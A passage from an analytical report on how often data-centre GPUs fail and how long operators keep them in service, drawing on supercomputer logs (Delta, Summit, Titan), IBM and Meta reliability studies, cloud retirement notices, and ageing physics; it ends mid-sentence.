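Other supercomputers provide far more data on memory errors than Delta alone, but less on replacements. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares Delta with two larger machines, Polaris and Perlmutter. The logs from the three machines cover 10,693 GPUs and 67.77 million GPU-hours. All the GPUs are A100s except 400 A40s on Delta, which use a different type of memory.

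Polaris had about 2,500 times as many double-bit errors per GPU per day as Delta, but 98% of Polaris's errors occurred on a single day, 26 October 2023. One bad spot in memory can produce thousands of errors as a program keeps reading it, so the number of affected GPUs is a better guide to how many chips might need replacing.

| Supercomputer | GPUs | Days logged | GPUs with a double-bit error | Share of GPUs |
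|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (Zhu and colleagues) | 849 | 388 | 2 | 0.24% |
| Polaris (Zhu and colleagues) | 2,240 | 259 | 68 | 3.0% |
| Perlmutter (Zhu and colleagues) | 7,604 | 326 | 35 | 0.46% |
| Summit, V100s (Oles and colleagues) | 27,756 | 868 | 112 | 0.40% |

On this measure, the three newer machines differ by a factor of about 13. The true difference may be smaller, because the Polaris figure is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues give the share as 0.030%, although 68 of 2,240 is 3.0%, and they write elsewhere that it was below 0.53% on every machine. They found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilisation, so the remaining differences have no clear explanation. Delta was the most reliable of the three, which is a reason not to apply its replacement rate everywhere.

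Oles and colleagues counted 295 double-bit errors on Summit's GPUs between January 2020 and May 2022. Of the 112 affected GPUs, 33 had more than one error, and the operators took 11 of these out of service. Those 11 removals amount to 0.02% of the fleet a year, excluding GPUs that the operators removed for any other reason.

Summit's error data give a rough indication of how many GPUs were replaced in total. The machine had 27,756 GPUs installed, but Zhu and colleagues list 28,471 in the data, which cover 1,026 days. If the extra 715 are replacements, the operators replaced about 0.9% of the fleet a year. This is an inference, since some of the 715 could be there for other reasons, but it is close to the rates in the smaller fleets.

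The two studies give different advice about which GPUs to replace. On Summit, when a GPU had a second double-bit error, it typically came within 20 hours of the first, and a statistical model predicted errors much better for GPUs that had already had one. This supports removing GPUs with repeated errors. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that most affected GPUs had errors for only one to three weeks, and they advise against focusing on GPUs with a history of errors.

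The findings are compatible if a streak of errors ends once the GPU stops using the faulty memory. A100s can replace a faulty memory row with a spare at the next reset, while Summit's V100s could only retire pages and sometimes reached the limit on retired pages. It therefore makes sense to reset newer GPUs first and replace them only if the errors return.

### IBM's "2–5% a month"

The monthly failure rate of 2–5% in *ReviveMoE* combines an average and a worst case from IBM. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 2% of hosts crashed per month on average over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case.

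A host here is a whole server with eight A100s. The most common cause of crashes was failure of the baseboard that holds the GPUs, followed by faults in the links between the GPUs. In both cases, IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the vendor usually repaired or replaced it. Faulty memory modules in the host also caused crashes, but IBM's own staff could swap those.

At 2% a month, 100 hosts would have 24 crashes a year. Those hosts contain 800 GPUs, which makes three crashes a year per 100 GPUs. If IBM replaced one GPU after each crash, it would replace 3% of its GPUs a year. The true figure could be lower, because some crashes didn't involve a GPU. It could also be higher if the vendor exchanged whole baseboards, since each exchange would remove eight GPUs, most of them probably healthy. Google's TPU v4 machines failed about as often as IBM's hosts, with 29 failures per 100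 machines a year.

IBM's count leaves out faults that didn't crash the host. The most common problem overall was a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, which a reset fixed at least 95% of the time. IBM kept about 10% of its nodes in reserve so it could always restart a job at full size. That is twice the reserve in the Delta simulation, but neither figure is a rate of loss.

Heavier or different use might also raise the replacement rate. Meta's two A100 research clusters have the same design, yet *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports that Meta swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger one. The larger cluster's overall failure rate was 2.8 times as high. Meta suggests that the larger cluster's workloads put more strain on the GPUs. If the smaller cluster had Delta's pooled rate of 0.45%, a threefold difference would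 put the larger one at about 1.4%.

Cloud operators have replacement rates but seldom publish them. Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for both its Nvidia GPUs and its newer AMD MI350X GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the AMD fleet is "steadily converging" towards the Nvidia fleet on this and other measures. ByteDance records each fault in a maintenance ticket. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that in one ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 41% of tickets were for hardware, 46% for software and 13% for the building or its environment. These shares don't give a failure rate. One fault ByteDance tracks is a GPU exceeding the company's own limit on uncorrected errors, so its threshold for action may differ from Nvidia's or Delta's.

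For a large, busy fleet, a replacement rate of 0.5–3% a year is a reasonable working range. The counts from Delta and the second-hand V100s support the lower part. The upper part depends on IBM's crashes and an assumption about how many GPUs had to be replaced after each one. No large operator appears to have published evidence that would support a rate near 9%.

### What replacement counts miss

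Replacement rates usually leave out chips that fail during burn-in, the period of testing before a system opens to users. Delta's staff also replaced hardware during burn-in, but the count of six excludes those replacements. Critical errors occurred every 0.15 hours across the system while staff were testing it and fixing its software, and every 1.4 hours once it was in regular operation. An operator who buys 1,000 chips and rejects 20 in testing has lost 2% of them, even if the replacement rate in service is 0.5% a year.

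The chips in the second-hand cluster had also been screened. Cao and colleagues stress-tested the used V100s and removed the unsuitable ones before they began counting failures, so the low failure rate describes chips that had survived years in a data centre and then passed a stress test.

Silent data corruption can also keep a faulty chip in service, because nobody knows it is faulty. Check bits can't reveal a mistake in the arithmetic that produced the data. If a damaged circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the chip stores the wrong answer with valid check bits, the job continues, and the chip still counts as healthy.

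Faulty memory can have the same effect. At IBM, corrupted GPU memory sometimes produced no error message, and the first sign was an unexpected rise in the model's training loss, the measure of its prediction error. The two quicker levels of Nvidia's diagnostic test missed the problem. The third level found it, but that test can't run while the GPU is doing other work, so Gershon and colleagues ran it only on idle machines, which leaves fewer chances to test when a cluster is busy.

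Known cases of silent data corruption are rare. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes to Meta a finding that it affects about one machine in 1,000, but this figure is second-hand and not specific to GPU servers. Meta's 32,000-GPU training job gives more direct evidence. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of its interruptions, or 5.5%, to silent data corruption and other numerical problems.

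Even if each of those interruptions had come from a different GPU, only about 0.12% of the GPUs would have been faulty. Faulty chips have a much larger effect on the work than that share suggests, because a single chip that computes wrong numbers can spoil the results of thousands of others. No one knows how many chips make errors too small or too rare to notice.

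## Does heavy use wear accelerators out within a few years?

The published failure data contradict the claim, made in many articles about AI spending, that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years under heavy load. The claim goes back to a single remark by an unnamed person.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

In October 2024, an anonymous technology investor called Tech Fund posted a remark by a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect said that cloud companies run their AI GPUs at 60–70% utilisation, and that at that rate a GPU lasts one or two years, or three at most. Shilov, who reported the remark in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* on the news site Tom's Hardware, could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more.

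The remark, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", was a guess. Goedecke traced it back to the post in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. The remark resembles others that Tech Fund took from Tegus, which pays industry insiders for interviews. Goedecke argues that such experts have a reason to sound confident, and that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it.

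Later writers dropped the hedges. TrendForce, a market research firm, repeated the Tom's Hardware report. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an October 2025 post on a Princeton policy blog, Kshirsagar wrote that "technical analyses have converged" on one to three years. The only evidence he describes for physical wear is the unnamed architect's estimate. The rest concerns newer chips making old ones obsolete, which affects economic life. He concluded that companies depreciate the chips over about twice as many years as they should, though he invited corrections.

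Shilov's article also contains a figure, derived from Meta's Llama 3 run, that conflicts with its headline. The figure is an interruption rate of 9% a year, or about 27% over three years. Even if every interruption had destroyed a GPU, about three-quarters of the GPUs would still be working after three years.

The A100s in the supercomputer Delta provide a more direct test. They were busy 51% of the time for almost two and a half years, and staff replaced four of the 448. At 65% utilisation, they would have done the same work in 1.9 years, and most of them should have failed by then if the architect were right. Delta's chips run cool, so this result may not apply to hotter ones. But the French supercomputer Jean Zay keeps its GPUs busy 85–94% of the time for five to six years before moving them to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large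 Language Model* (2026).

### How chips and circuit boards age

Accelerators do wear out eventually, in several ways. Electrons flowing through a chip's narrow wires push metal atoms along with them, a process called electromigration. Over years, this can open a gap in a wire or pile up enough metal to touch the next one. Engineers usually model it with Black's equation:

median time to failure ∝ j⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ/kT)

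Here j is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, n is usually between 1 and 2, and T is the temperature. Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If n is 2, raising the current by 10% shortens the wire's life by about 17%. Designers choose wire widths to give the chip a target lifetime at its rated temperature and current.

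Transistors also slow down with use. Voltage and heat trap electric charge in each transistor's thin insulating layer, and fast-moving electrons damage the same layer. Both effects raise the voltage at which the transistor switches. Chip makers leave a safety margin in the clock speed or voltage, so the ageing has no visible effect until it uses up the margin. The slowest circuits then start to take longer than a clock cycle and can produce wrong results. The insulating layer can also break down suddenly and short the transistor.

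Changes in temperature do the most damage to solder joints. A circuit board expands several times as much as silicon when it warms up, so repeated heating and cooling strains the joints between them until some crack. The damage per cycle grows roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so a 40°C swing does about four times as much damage as a 20°C one. High utilisation alone is therefore a poor measure of stress, because solder joints can wear more slowly in a GPU that runs steadily at full load than in one that keeps stopping and starting.

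Moisture and sulphur-bearing gases in the air corrode the metal in connectors and small components. Corrosion can continue while a chip is idle, although heat usually speeds it up.

Capacitors and fans age faster than most chips. Electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the supply of power, slowly dry out, and as a rule of thumb their life halves with every 10°C rise in temperature. Fan bearings wear as they turn. Fans are easy to replace, but a failed component soldered to the GPU's board can put the whole GPU out of service.

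### How much difference temperature makes

The Arrhenius formula estimates how much faster a heat-driven process runs at a higher temperature:

acceleration = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the lower temperature and T₂ the higher one, both in kelvin, and k is 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. Suppose a process has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, and the temperature rises from 65°C to 85°C:

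- T₁ = 338 K and T₂ = 358 K
- 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ = 0.000165
- acceleration = exp(0.7 ÷ 0.0000862 × 0.000165) ≈ 3.8

A part that this process would destroy in ten years at 85°C would last about 38 years at 65°C. The result depends heavily on the activation energy. The same 20°C difference changes the lifetime by a factor of 1.8 at 0.3 electronvolts and 6.8 at 1.0. The formula also applies to only one process at a time, so multiplying a GPU's whole failure rate by 3.8 would be wrong. Many failures come from defects or bad connections that heat affects differently.

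Higher chip power doesn't shorten life by a fixed amount, because ageing depends on the temperature, voltage and current density inside the chip. An H100 can draw 700 watts, about three times as much as the GPUs of 2012, and newer chips draw 1,000 watts or more. But a 1,000-watt chip can run cooler than a 300-watt one if it has a better cooling system.

Liquid cooling also removes many of the fans, but it adds pumps and seals, and a leak can damage several GPUs at once. Operators may use the extra cooling capacity to run chips harder or use warmer water, which would reduce the benefit. Large training jobs add further stress by repeatedly heating and cooling thousands of GPUs as they start and stop together. No published data show the net effect over six years.

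### Titan's defective resistors

The best long-run record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per node. It entered service in late 2012 and retired on 2 August 2019 (Wang, Oral and colleagues, *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. The dataset's catalogue entry has "hours" instead of years, which must be a mistake, since 100,000 hours would be less than six hours per GPU.

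Titan had hardware trouble from the start. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that the supercomputer completed 92–93% of the work in 14 days of stress tests, short of the required 95%. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once.

The circuit-board problem took years to appear. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan's GPUs at first caused about one failure a week, when Oak Ridge had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit memory errors ended 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the peak, when Titan was about three and a half years old, it lost an average of 12 nodes a day.

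By late 2016, Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the computer's maker, Cray, had found a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, though the GPU chip itself was sound. Ostrouchov and colleagues linked the failures to defective resistors on the card.

Technicians couldn't easily repair the cards, and Nvidia no longer made them and hadn't planned for so many failures when arranging spare parts. Suppliers eventually found or manufactured enough cards for Oak Ridge to replace about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July. Nvidia used a model based on age, location and exposure to heat to choose which GPUs to replace. The model was more than 90% accurate at the peak of the failures.

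The failure counts from Zimmer and colleagues convert into these annual rates:

| GPUs | Number | Reported failures | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the early years | 18,688 | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All, at the peak | 18,688 | 12 a day | 23% |
| Originals left after July 2017 | 9,188 | 5 a day | 20% |
| Replacements after July 2017 | 9,500 | 1 a day | 3.8% |

The last two rows are rough, because they are round numbers that Zimmer and colleagues used in a worked example of job scheduling. The last figure is probably too high. At one failure a day, more than 700 of the new GPUs would have failed by the time Titan closed, but *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few did.

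Large jobs usually ran on a mix of old and new GPUs, so failures of the old ones still interrupted them. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would fail every 11 hours on old GPUs alone and every 57 hours on new ones. From July 2017, Oak Ridge's scheduling software gave large jobs the nodes with new GPUs first. The share of double-bit failures that hit jobs using at least a fifth of the machine fell from around 55% before the change to 32% in early 2018, although it rose again in some months when users ran more very large jobs.

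### Where the GPUs failed

Heat strongly affected which GPUs failed first. Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. GPUs in the top cage failed soonest, and those in the bottom cage lasted longest. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) reanalysed the data with a neural network and found the same order.

Min, Hong and colleagues studied double-bit memory errors and disconnections, in which the node's main processor lost contact with the GPU. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of a failing resistor. The height of the cage mattered more for disconnections than for memory errors, which suggests that disconnections were more sensitive to heat. GPUs in the row of cabinets near a wall also failed earlier than those in the row facing open space, where heat could escape more easily.

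Some of the pattern followed the order in which the network connected the cabinets, even where cabinets next to each other in the network stood far apart in the room. Titan's scheduling software assigned nodes in an order based on the network, and some nodes received far more work than others. Ostrouchov and colleagues also found that failures were related to cooling and job scheduling. Heavy use probably shortened the lives of some GPUs by keeping them hotter for longer. Because the defect was sensitive to heat, these failures don't show how much heavy use would shorten the life of a sound GPU.

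### Survival at three and six years

According to Goedecke's reading of a graph by Ostrouchov and colleagues, more than 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. At six years, survival there was above 90% in the two best node positions and above 60% in the worst. The bottom cage was the coolest third of the machine, and GPUs in the other two cages did worse, but these figures still contradict a three-year maximum lifespan. Most of the failures came after three years. Min, Hong and colleagues found that disconnections, and one of two clusters of memory errors, peaked at around 3.5 years.

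Their cleaned dataset also allows a rough estimate for the whole machine. It covers 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, including some early replacements, and counts only the first failure of each GPU:

- first failures: 1,127 disconnections + 3,093 memory errors = 4,220
- operating time: about 100,000 GPU-years
- annual rate: 4,220 ÷ 100,000 = 4.2%

This estimate includes the newer GPUs' operating time but not their failures. If about 9,200 of the original GPUs ran for six years and 9,500 for four, they accumulated about 93,000 GPU-years, which gives an estimate of 4.5%.

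A rate of about 4% a year is several times higher than the replacement rates on Delta, but it is a poor forecast for other fleets. The defective resistor raised it, but Oak Ridge also lowered it by removing thousands of the GPUs most likely to fail, many before they failed. A first memory error didn't always mean that a GPU had reached the end of its life, since these errors can occur in healthy GPUs and Oak Ridge waited for several errors before removing one. The rate also changed greatly over time, staying close to zero for more than two years and then rising above 20%.

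The other 15,099 GPUs in the dataset never had a recorded failure of either kind. Some were removed during the mass replacement and others were still working when Titan closed, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that Oak Ridge needed the space for its next machine, Frontier, and recycled the parts because even sections of Titan weren't worth the cost of power and cooling.

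### Why some authors say 2.8 years

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a much shorter lifetime from the same machine. It puts the average time before a Titan GPU failed at 2.8 years and converts this into a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 30,000 failures, seven times the 4,220 in the cleaned dataset.

The likeliest explanation is that 2.8 years is the average age of the GPUs that failed, which leaves out all those that didn't. Suppose 100 GPUs enter service, 20 fail at an average age of 2.8 years, and the other 80 are still working when the machine closes after six years. The average age at failure is 2.8 years, but the annual failure rate is

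20 ÷ (20 × 2.8 + 80 × 6) = 3.7%

Averaging the service time of every GPU would also understate how long they last. Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, including replacements, and 100,000 GPU-years of service, or roughly three years per GPU. But that average only measures time in the machine, and many GPUs still worked when they were removed. The 4% estimate avoids both errors because it includes the operating time of the GPUs that survived as well as those that failed.

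### Does the failure rate rise by year six?

On Titan, the GPU failure rate rose long before year six. Min, Hong and colleagues fitted Weibull curves to the failures, and their results imply a shape parameter of about 5 for disconnections. At that value, a four-year-old GPU is about 16 times as likely to disconnect in the next month as a two-year-old one.

Fitting the memory errors required a mixture of two curves. One, with a weight of 60%, had a shape of about 7, which means the hazard rose even more steeply. The other had an estimated shape of 0.6, but the plausible range, from 0.3 to 1.2, allows for a falling, level or slightly rising hazard. Many of the GPUs may have had resistors that were bound to fail at around the same age, while the rest failed rarely and showed no clear sign of ageing. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no direct evidence of the causes.

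The newer GPUs can't show whether sound hardware wears out by year six, because Oak Ridge installed them after the start of 2016 and even the oldest had run for only about three and a half years when Titan closed.

To separate ordinary ageing from the defect, *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) models Oak Ridge's monthly decisions to keep or replace each GPU, excluding replacements linked to manufacturing defects. The estimated value of keeping a GPU fell with age, about three times as fast in the hottest cage as in the coolest. But the effect was small. In the model's units, six years of ageing lowered the value by 0.4 in the coolest cage and 1.3 in the hottest, compared with 8.7 for a single failure. Many of these GPUs probably had the same type of resistor, so even this small effect may not reflect ordinary wear.

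Titan therefore shows that a fleet can seem very reliable for two years and then fail rapidly because of one cheap part. There is no comparable evidence on whether sound GPUs start to wear out by year six. Jean Zay's practice suggests that many survive five or six years of intensive use, but it doesn't show how many its operators replaced during that time.

The record is even shorter for H100s and later chips. The first H100s reached customers in late 2022, so the oldest are only about four years old, and Delta's replacement count for them covers less than five months. Blackwell GPUs are newer. These chips may also wear differently from Titan's K20X GPUs, which had ordinary memory chips soldered to the card. An H100 has high-bandwidth memory, whose many tiny connections could crack with heating and cooling.

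Large operators could answer much of this from their own records. If an operator had 10,000 H100s of the same age and replaced 1% of them one year and 2% the next, replacements would rise from 100 to 200, a far larger increase than chance could explain. Companies that bought tens of thousands of H100s in 2023 should already know whether the failure rate rose in the third year, but none appears to have published replacement rates by age.

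## How long do operators keep accelerators in service?

Cloud companies have typically kept a GPU model available for seven to nine years after first renting it out. Most individual chips serve for less time, because operators keep buying a model after they introduce it.

The best public records are the notices cloud companies send before withdrawing a type of machine. Google Cloud lists shutdown dates for the K80 and P100, two Nvidia GPUs older than the V100. Microsoft planned to retire both from Azure on 31 August 2023, but later moved the P100 date to 6 September, according to its notice *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. It retired NCv3, its main series of V100 machines, in most Azure regions on 30 September 2025.

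Start dates come mainly from the trade press. AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016) and *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) cover the K80 and P100. AWSInsider's *With P3 Instances, AWS Pushes Bounds of GPU Computing* (2017) covers the V100 at AWS, Amazon's cloud. Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, the P100 in April 2016 and the V100 in May 2017.

| Cloud and chip | First offered | Withdrawn | Years since Nvidia announced the chip | Longest possible service there, in years |
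|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, K80 | 2016 | Aug–Sept 2023 | 8.8 | About 7 |
| Azure, P100 | 2016 or later | 6 Sept 2023 | 7.4 | 7 or less |
| Azure, V100 (NCv3) | Late 2017 or later | 30 Sept 2025, most regions | 8.4 | 8 or less |
| Google Cloud, K80 | Feb 2017 | 1 May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Google Cloud, P100 | Sept 2017 | 15 Sept 2026 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| AWS, K80 | About Oct 2016 | No public date | – | – |
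| AWS, V100 | Oct 2017 | Still on sale in May 2026 | 9.0 so far | 8.5 so far |

Microsoft set different retirement dates by region for Azure's NCv3 machines, which use V100s. Several regions could keep them until dates between February and June 2026, and one in northern China has until June 2027. The retirement covers only the NCv3 series, and Microsoft's migration guide still recommends another type of V100 server to customers whose current machines will be retired in May 2027.

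AWS's retirements are harder to date because it tends to phase out old machines without announcing an end date. Cloudera's *Deprecation Notices* tell users of its software to move off one type of V100 machine because AWS is phasing it out. Holori's price list *ml.p3.2xlarge* showed the V100 still available by the hour in May 2026, but not on one-year or three-year terms. A listing is weaker evidence than a retirement notice because AWS keeps some old types of ordinary server on sale by running them on newer hardware, according to answers on the forum AWS re:Post. There is no sign that it has done this with V100s.

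### The age of a design and the age of a chip

The last two columns of the table differ by up to 2.3 years, and writers often confuse them. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* quotes a claim that Azure's 2023 retirements imply a service life of seven to nine years. That count starts when Nvidia launched the chips, but Azure's oldest machines of these types date from 2016, so none of its K80s or P100s could have served customers for much more than seven years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, makes the opposite mistake with Google's P100s. He says Google withdrew them nine years after the chip's launch, but it withdrew them nine years after it began offering them and more than ten years after Nvidia announced them.

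Even the last column gives only the age of the oldest possible unit, and any later purchases bring the average age below that. Google hasn't published its purchase dates, but if it bought its K80s at an even pace over the first three years, for example, their ages on the shutdown date would have ranged from 4.2 to 7.2 years, with an average of 5.7. P100s bought in the same way would have averaged 7.5 years.

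Operators may also have removed many units before the final date, for example by not replacing those that failed. But a chip can also be used again after its owner withdraws it, as were the 128 second-hand V100s in the cluster described earlier.

Supercomputers give a cleaner measure of service life, since their operators buy most of the GPUs at about the same time. Oak Ridge's Summit ran its V100s for about six years, from 2018 to 2024. Zeoli reports that they were busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years.

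Titan, Summit's predecessor, ran for almost seven years, though about half its GPUs were later replacements. Goedecke points out that it could have kept running, but Oak Ridge had a better use for the money and maintenance effort. Summit was also still working when it closed. Oak Ridge retired each machine as a whole, while most of its GPUs still worked.

### Old chips that are still busy

In October 2025, Amin Vahdat, who leads AI infrastructure at Google, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs had "100 percent utilization". His statement is often cited as proof that accelerators last a long time. Chips of that age would belong to the second and third TPU generations, from 2017 and 2018.

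Vahdat didn't say how many of the original chips were left. Google could have scrapped nine-tenths of its 2017 TPUs and still be fully using the rest. He also didn't define utilisation, which could mean that every chip was assigned to a job, whether or not the job kept it busy. And "seven- and eight-year-old" could describe the design, so some of the units might be younger.

In a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, he explained that users would all prefer the latest generation, but "they'll take whatever they can get", because shortages of power, land, permits and parts were limiting new supply. Those shortages have continued. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon has already allocated part of its large committed capacity for 2028. Full use during a shortage shows that the old chips work, but it is a poor guide to how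 long operators would keep them if new ones were plentiful.

The other statement came from Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, in February 2026. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), he said that customers still wanted A100 servers, so AWS had never retired a working one. Fintool's article is machine-written, but Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026), which covers the same event, also reports continued demand for older chips.

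Garman made an exception for failed units, so his statement doesn't show how often accelerators fail. Goedecke suggests that AWS might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in, but he finds Garman's claim more credible than an anonymous remark about three-year lifespans.

The A100s also weren't very old. AWS first offered them in 2020, so the oldest were little more than five years old when Garman spoke. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, so the youngest could have been about two. Garman said in the same interview that servers last five or six years, so hardly any A100s were due for retirement. His statement is good evidence that accelerators aren't routinely retired at three years, but it is almost no evidence about whether they stay in service into a seventh.

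Some operators now plan for longer service. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029. The headline of *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, from Tom's Hardware, describes that as nine years after deployment, which would be true only of A100s installed in 2020. CoreWeave has promised to keep the chips running, but how many of the original units will last that long won't be known until 2029.

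### From frontier training to lighter work

Vahdat told Latitude Media (2026) that teams training the most advanced AI models use a large site for one or two years, "probably not much more than that". They want the best available cluster, and a better one appears every year, so they move to newer chips at another site. The old site can then be used for inference, which means running finished models for users.

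Inference suits older sites because it doesn't need all the chips to work on one job. A large model may need many chips at once, but an operator can run separate copies on separate groups of chips and divide users' requests among them, so a site far smaller than a gigawatt can still do useful work. Much of an older site's network capacity is no longer needed, though. Vahdat told a16z's audience that the jobs left at these sites need far less of it than large-scale training does.

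Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs remain in use for the largest training runs. It defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from its public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. Epoch counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published.

The five designs in the sample from the V100 onwards have a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs have a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI puts more weight on the newer group because large-scale industrial training began with those chips. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each newer design, compared with 2.1 on each older one.

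Epoch AI considers a design's frontier use over once seven months have passed since the last frontier model that used it. Among designs from the V100 onwards, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were shorter than that. Epoch AI excludes designs used more recently so that unfinished lifespans don't count as finished ones. This may make the median too low, since the designs that stay in use longest are the last to enter the sample. Averaging only the ages of Titan's failed GPUs has a similar flaw.

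Other limitations affect the estimates in different directions. Companies publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the estimated lifespans slightly too long. Epoch AI couldn't identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, but it found that only nine of these could affect the result. Because the median is based on only five designs, one late model could change it noticeably.

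Epoch AI's 3.9 years is compatible with Vahdat's one or two because the figures measure different periods. Vahdat described how soon a leading developer moves its training away from a particular site. Epoch AI counts from a chip's release until the last frontier model trained on it is published, and that model's developer may have bought its chips years after the release.

Chips can stay in use longer for smaller training jobs. When Epoch AI included all the notable models in its database, the longest interval between a chip's release and its last use rose to 6.5 years. The median fell to 2.1 years, because the wider sample includes unpopular chips that developers soon stopped using.

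Accelerators can move to lighter work late in their service. Microsoft describes its K80 machines as a former flagship for demanding AI and scientific work. In their last years, they were popular for answering small, steady streams of requests that wouldn't have kept a faster GPU busy. Students and developers also used them to learn GPU programming and test code. Jean Zay's older GPUs similarly move to lighter work.

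Software can extend this stage. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who say that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. They also argue that operators can often use more old chips in place of fewer new ones for inference. This substitution works best when the operator has spare power and space, which Vahdat says are scarce.

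### Why working chips leave service

An accelerator needs current software as well as working hardware. Programs for Nvidia GPUs depend on CUDA, the company's programming toolkit. According to Zeoli, CUDA 13.0 dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation, in August 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch. Programs built with older versions can still run on a V100, but new software that requires CUDA 13 can't. Over time, the owner has to maintain old versions of more and more programs, or do without new models and security fixes.

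Nvidia made a similar change to its paid software for businesses. Version 8.0, released in November 2025, initially supported the V100. Nvidia's *End of Life Notices* record that the company retroactively removed that support in May 2026. V100 owners can stay on version 7, which has a longer support period. Age wasn't the only criterion, because Nvidia dropped some newer workstation GPUs at the same time and kept the T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018.

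When a manufacturer ends support for a chip, a cloud company may withdraw it as a result, though not immediately. Nvidia announced in June 2022 that support for the K80 would end, but Google Cloud kept offering it until May 2024.

Contracts also affect when operators retire accelerators. A cloud company that has sold a three-year commitment has to honour it or move the customer, so it usually stops selling long commitments well before the shutdown. Google will withdraw the T4 in August 2027 and has already stopped selling and renewing three-year commitments for it. Once Azure's V100 machines reach their retirement date, Microsoft no longer supports them or guarantees their availability.

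Server warranties commonly last three to five years. The chips keep working after a warranty expires, but the owner must pay for further cover or find its own replacements. A large operator can keep spares or take parts from retired servers, while a small one may find that a single failed baseboard makes a server not worth repairing. None of the cloud notices gives an expired warranty as the reason for a retirement.

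Old chips can also have too little memory for the largest models. The largest V100 server that AWS (2018) introduced has eight GPUs with 32 GB each, or 256 GB in total. A single GPU in the eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra server from AWS (2026) has about as much, and the whole server has 2.1 TB. Storing a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB

That just fits in the new server. It would take 63 V100s, spread over eight servers, not counting memory for the data the model produces as it runs. The V100s would then spend much of their time passing data between servers. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 16 GB and fits on one V100, so an old chip can remain useful for small models long after it has become impractical for the largest.

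Newer chips also save memory and time by calculating with shorter numbers. Nvidia added fast arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers with the H100 and on 4-bit ones with Blackwell. An older chip can save memory by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits each and converting them to a longer format before using them, but it doesn't get the faster arithmetic.

Some customers keep old chips because of the change in number formats. Garman said that certain AWS users can't move off the older hardware because their scientific calculations need more precision than Blackwell GPUs offer.

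## When does a working accelerator stop being worth running?

An A100 still rents for about three times what it costs to run, but an owner short of power could earn much more by replacing it with a newer chip.

### Two tests

In a building with spare power and space, an owner should keep running a chip as long as

r > c

Here r is the chip's revenue per hour, which is its hourly rent multiplied by the share of hours it is rented, and c is its running cost per hour. The running cost includes only what the owner would save by switching the chip off, such as electricity, cooling, repairs and any hosting fee the owner could stop paying. It excludes the purchase price, which is already spent. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole racks, arguing that an operator does better to accept any margin over running cost than to leave a powered rack idle.

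Where power is the limit, an old chip takes up capacity that a new one could use. The owner should keep it only as long as
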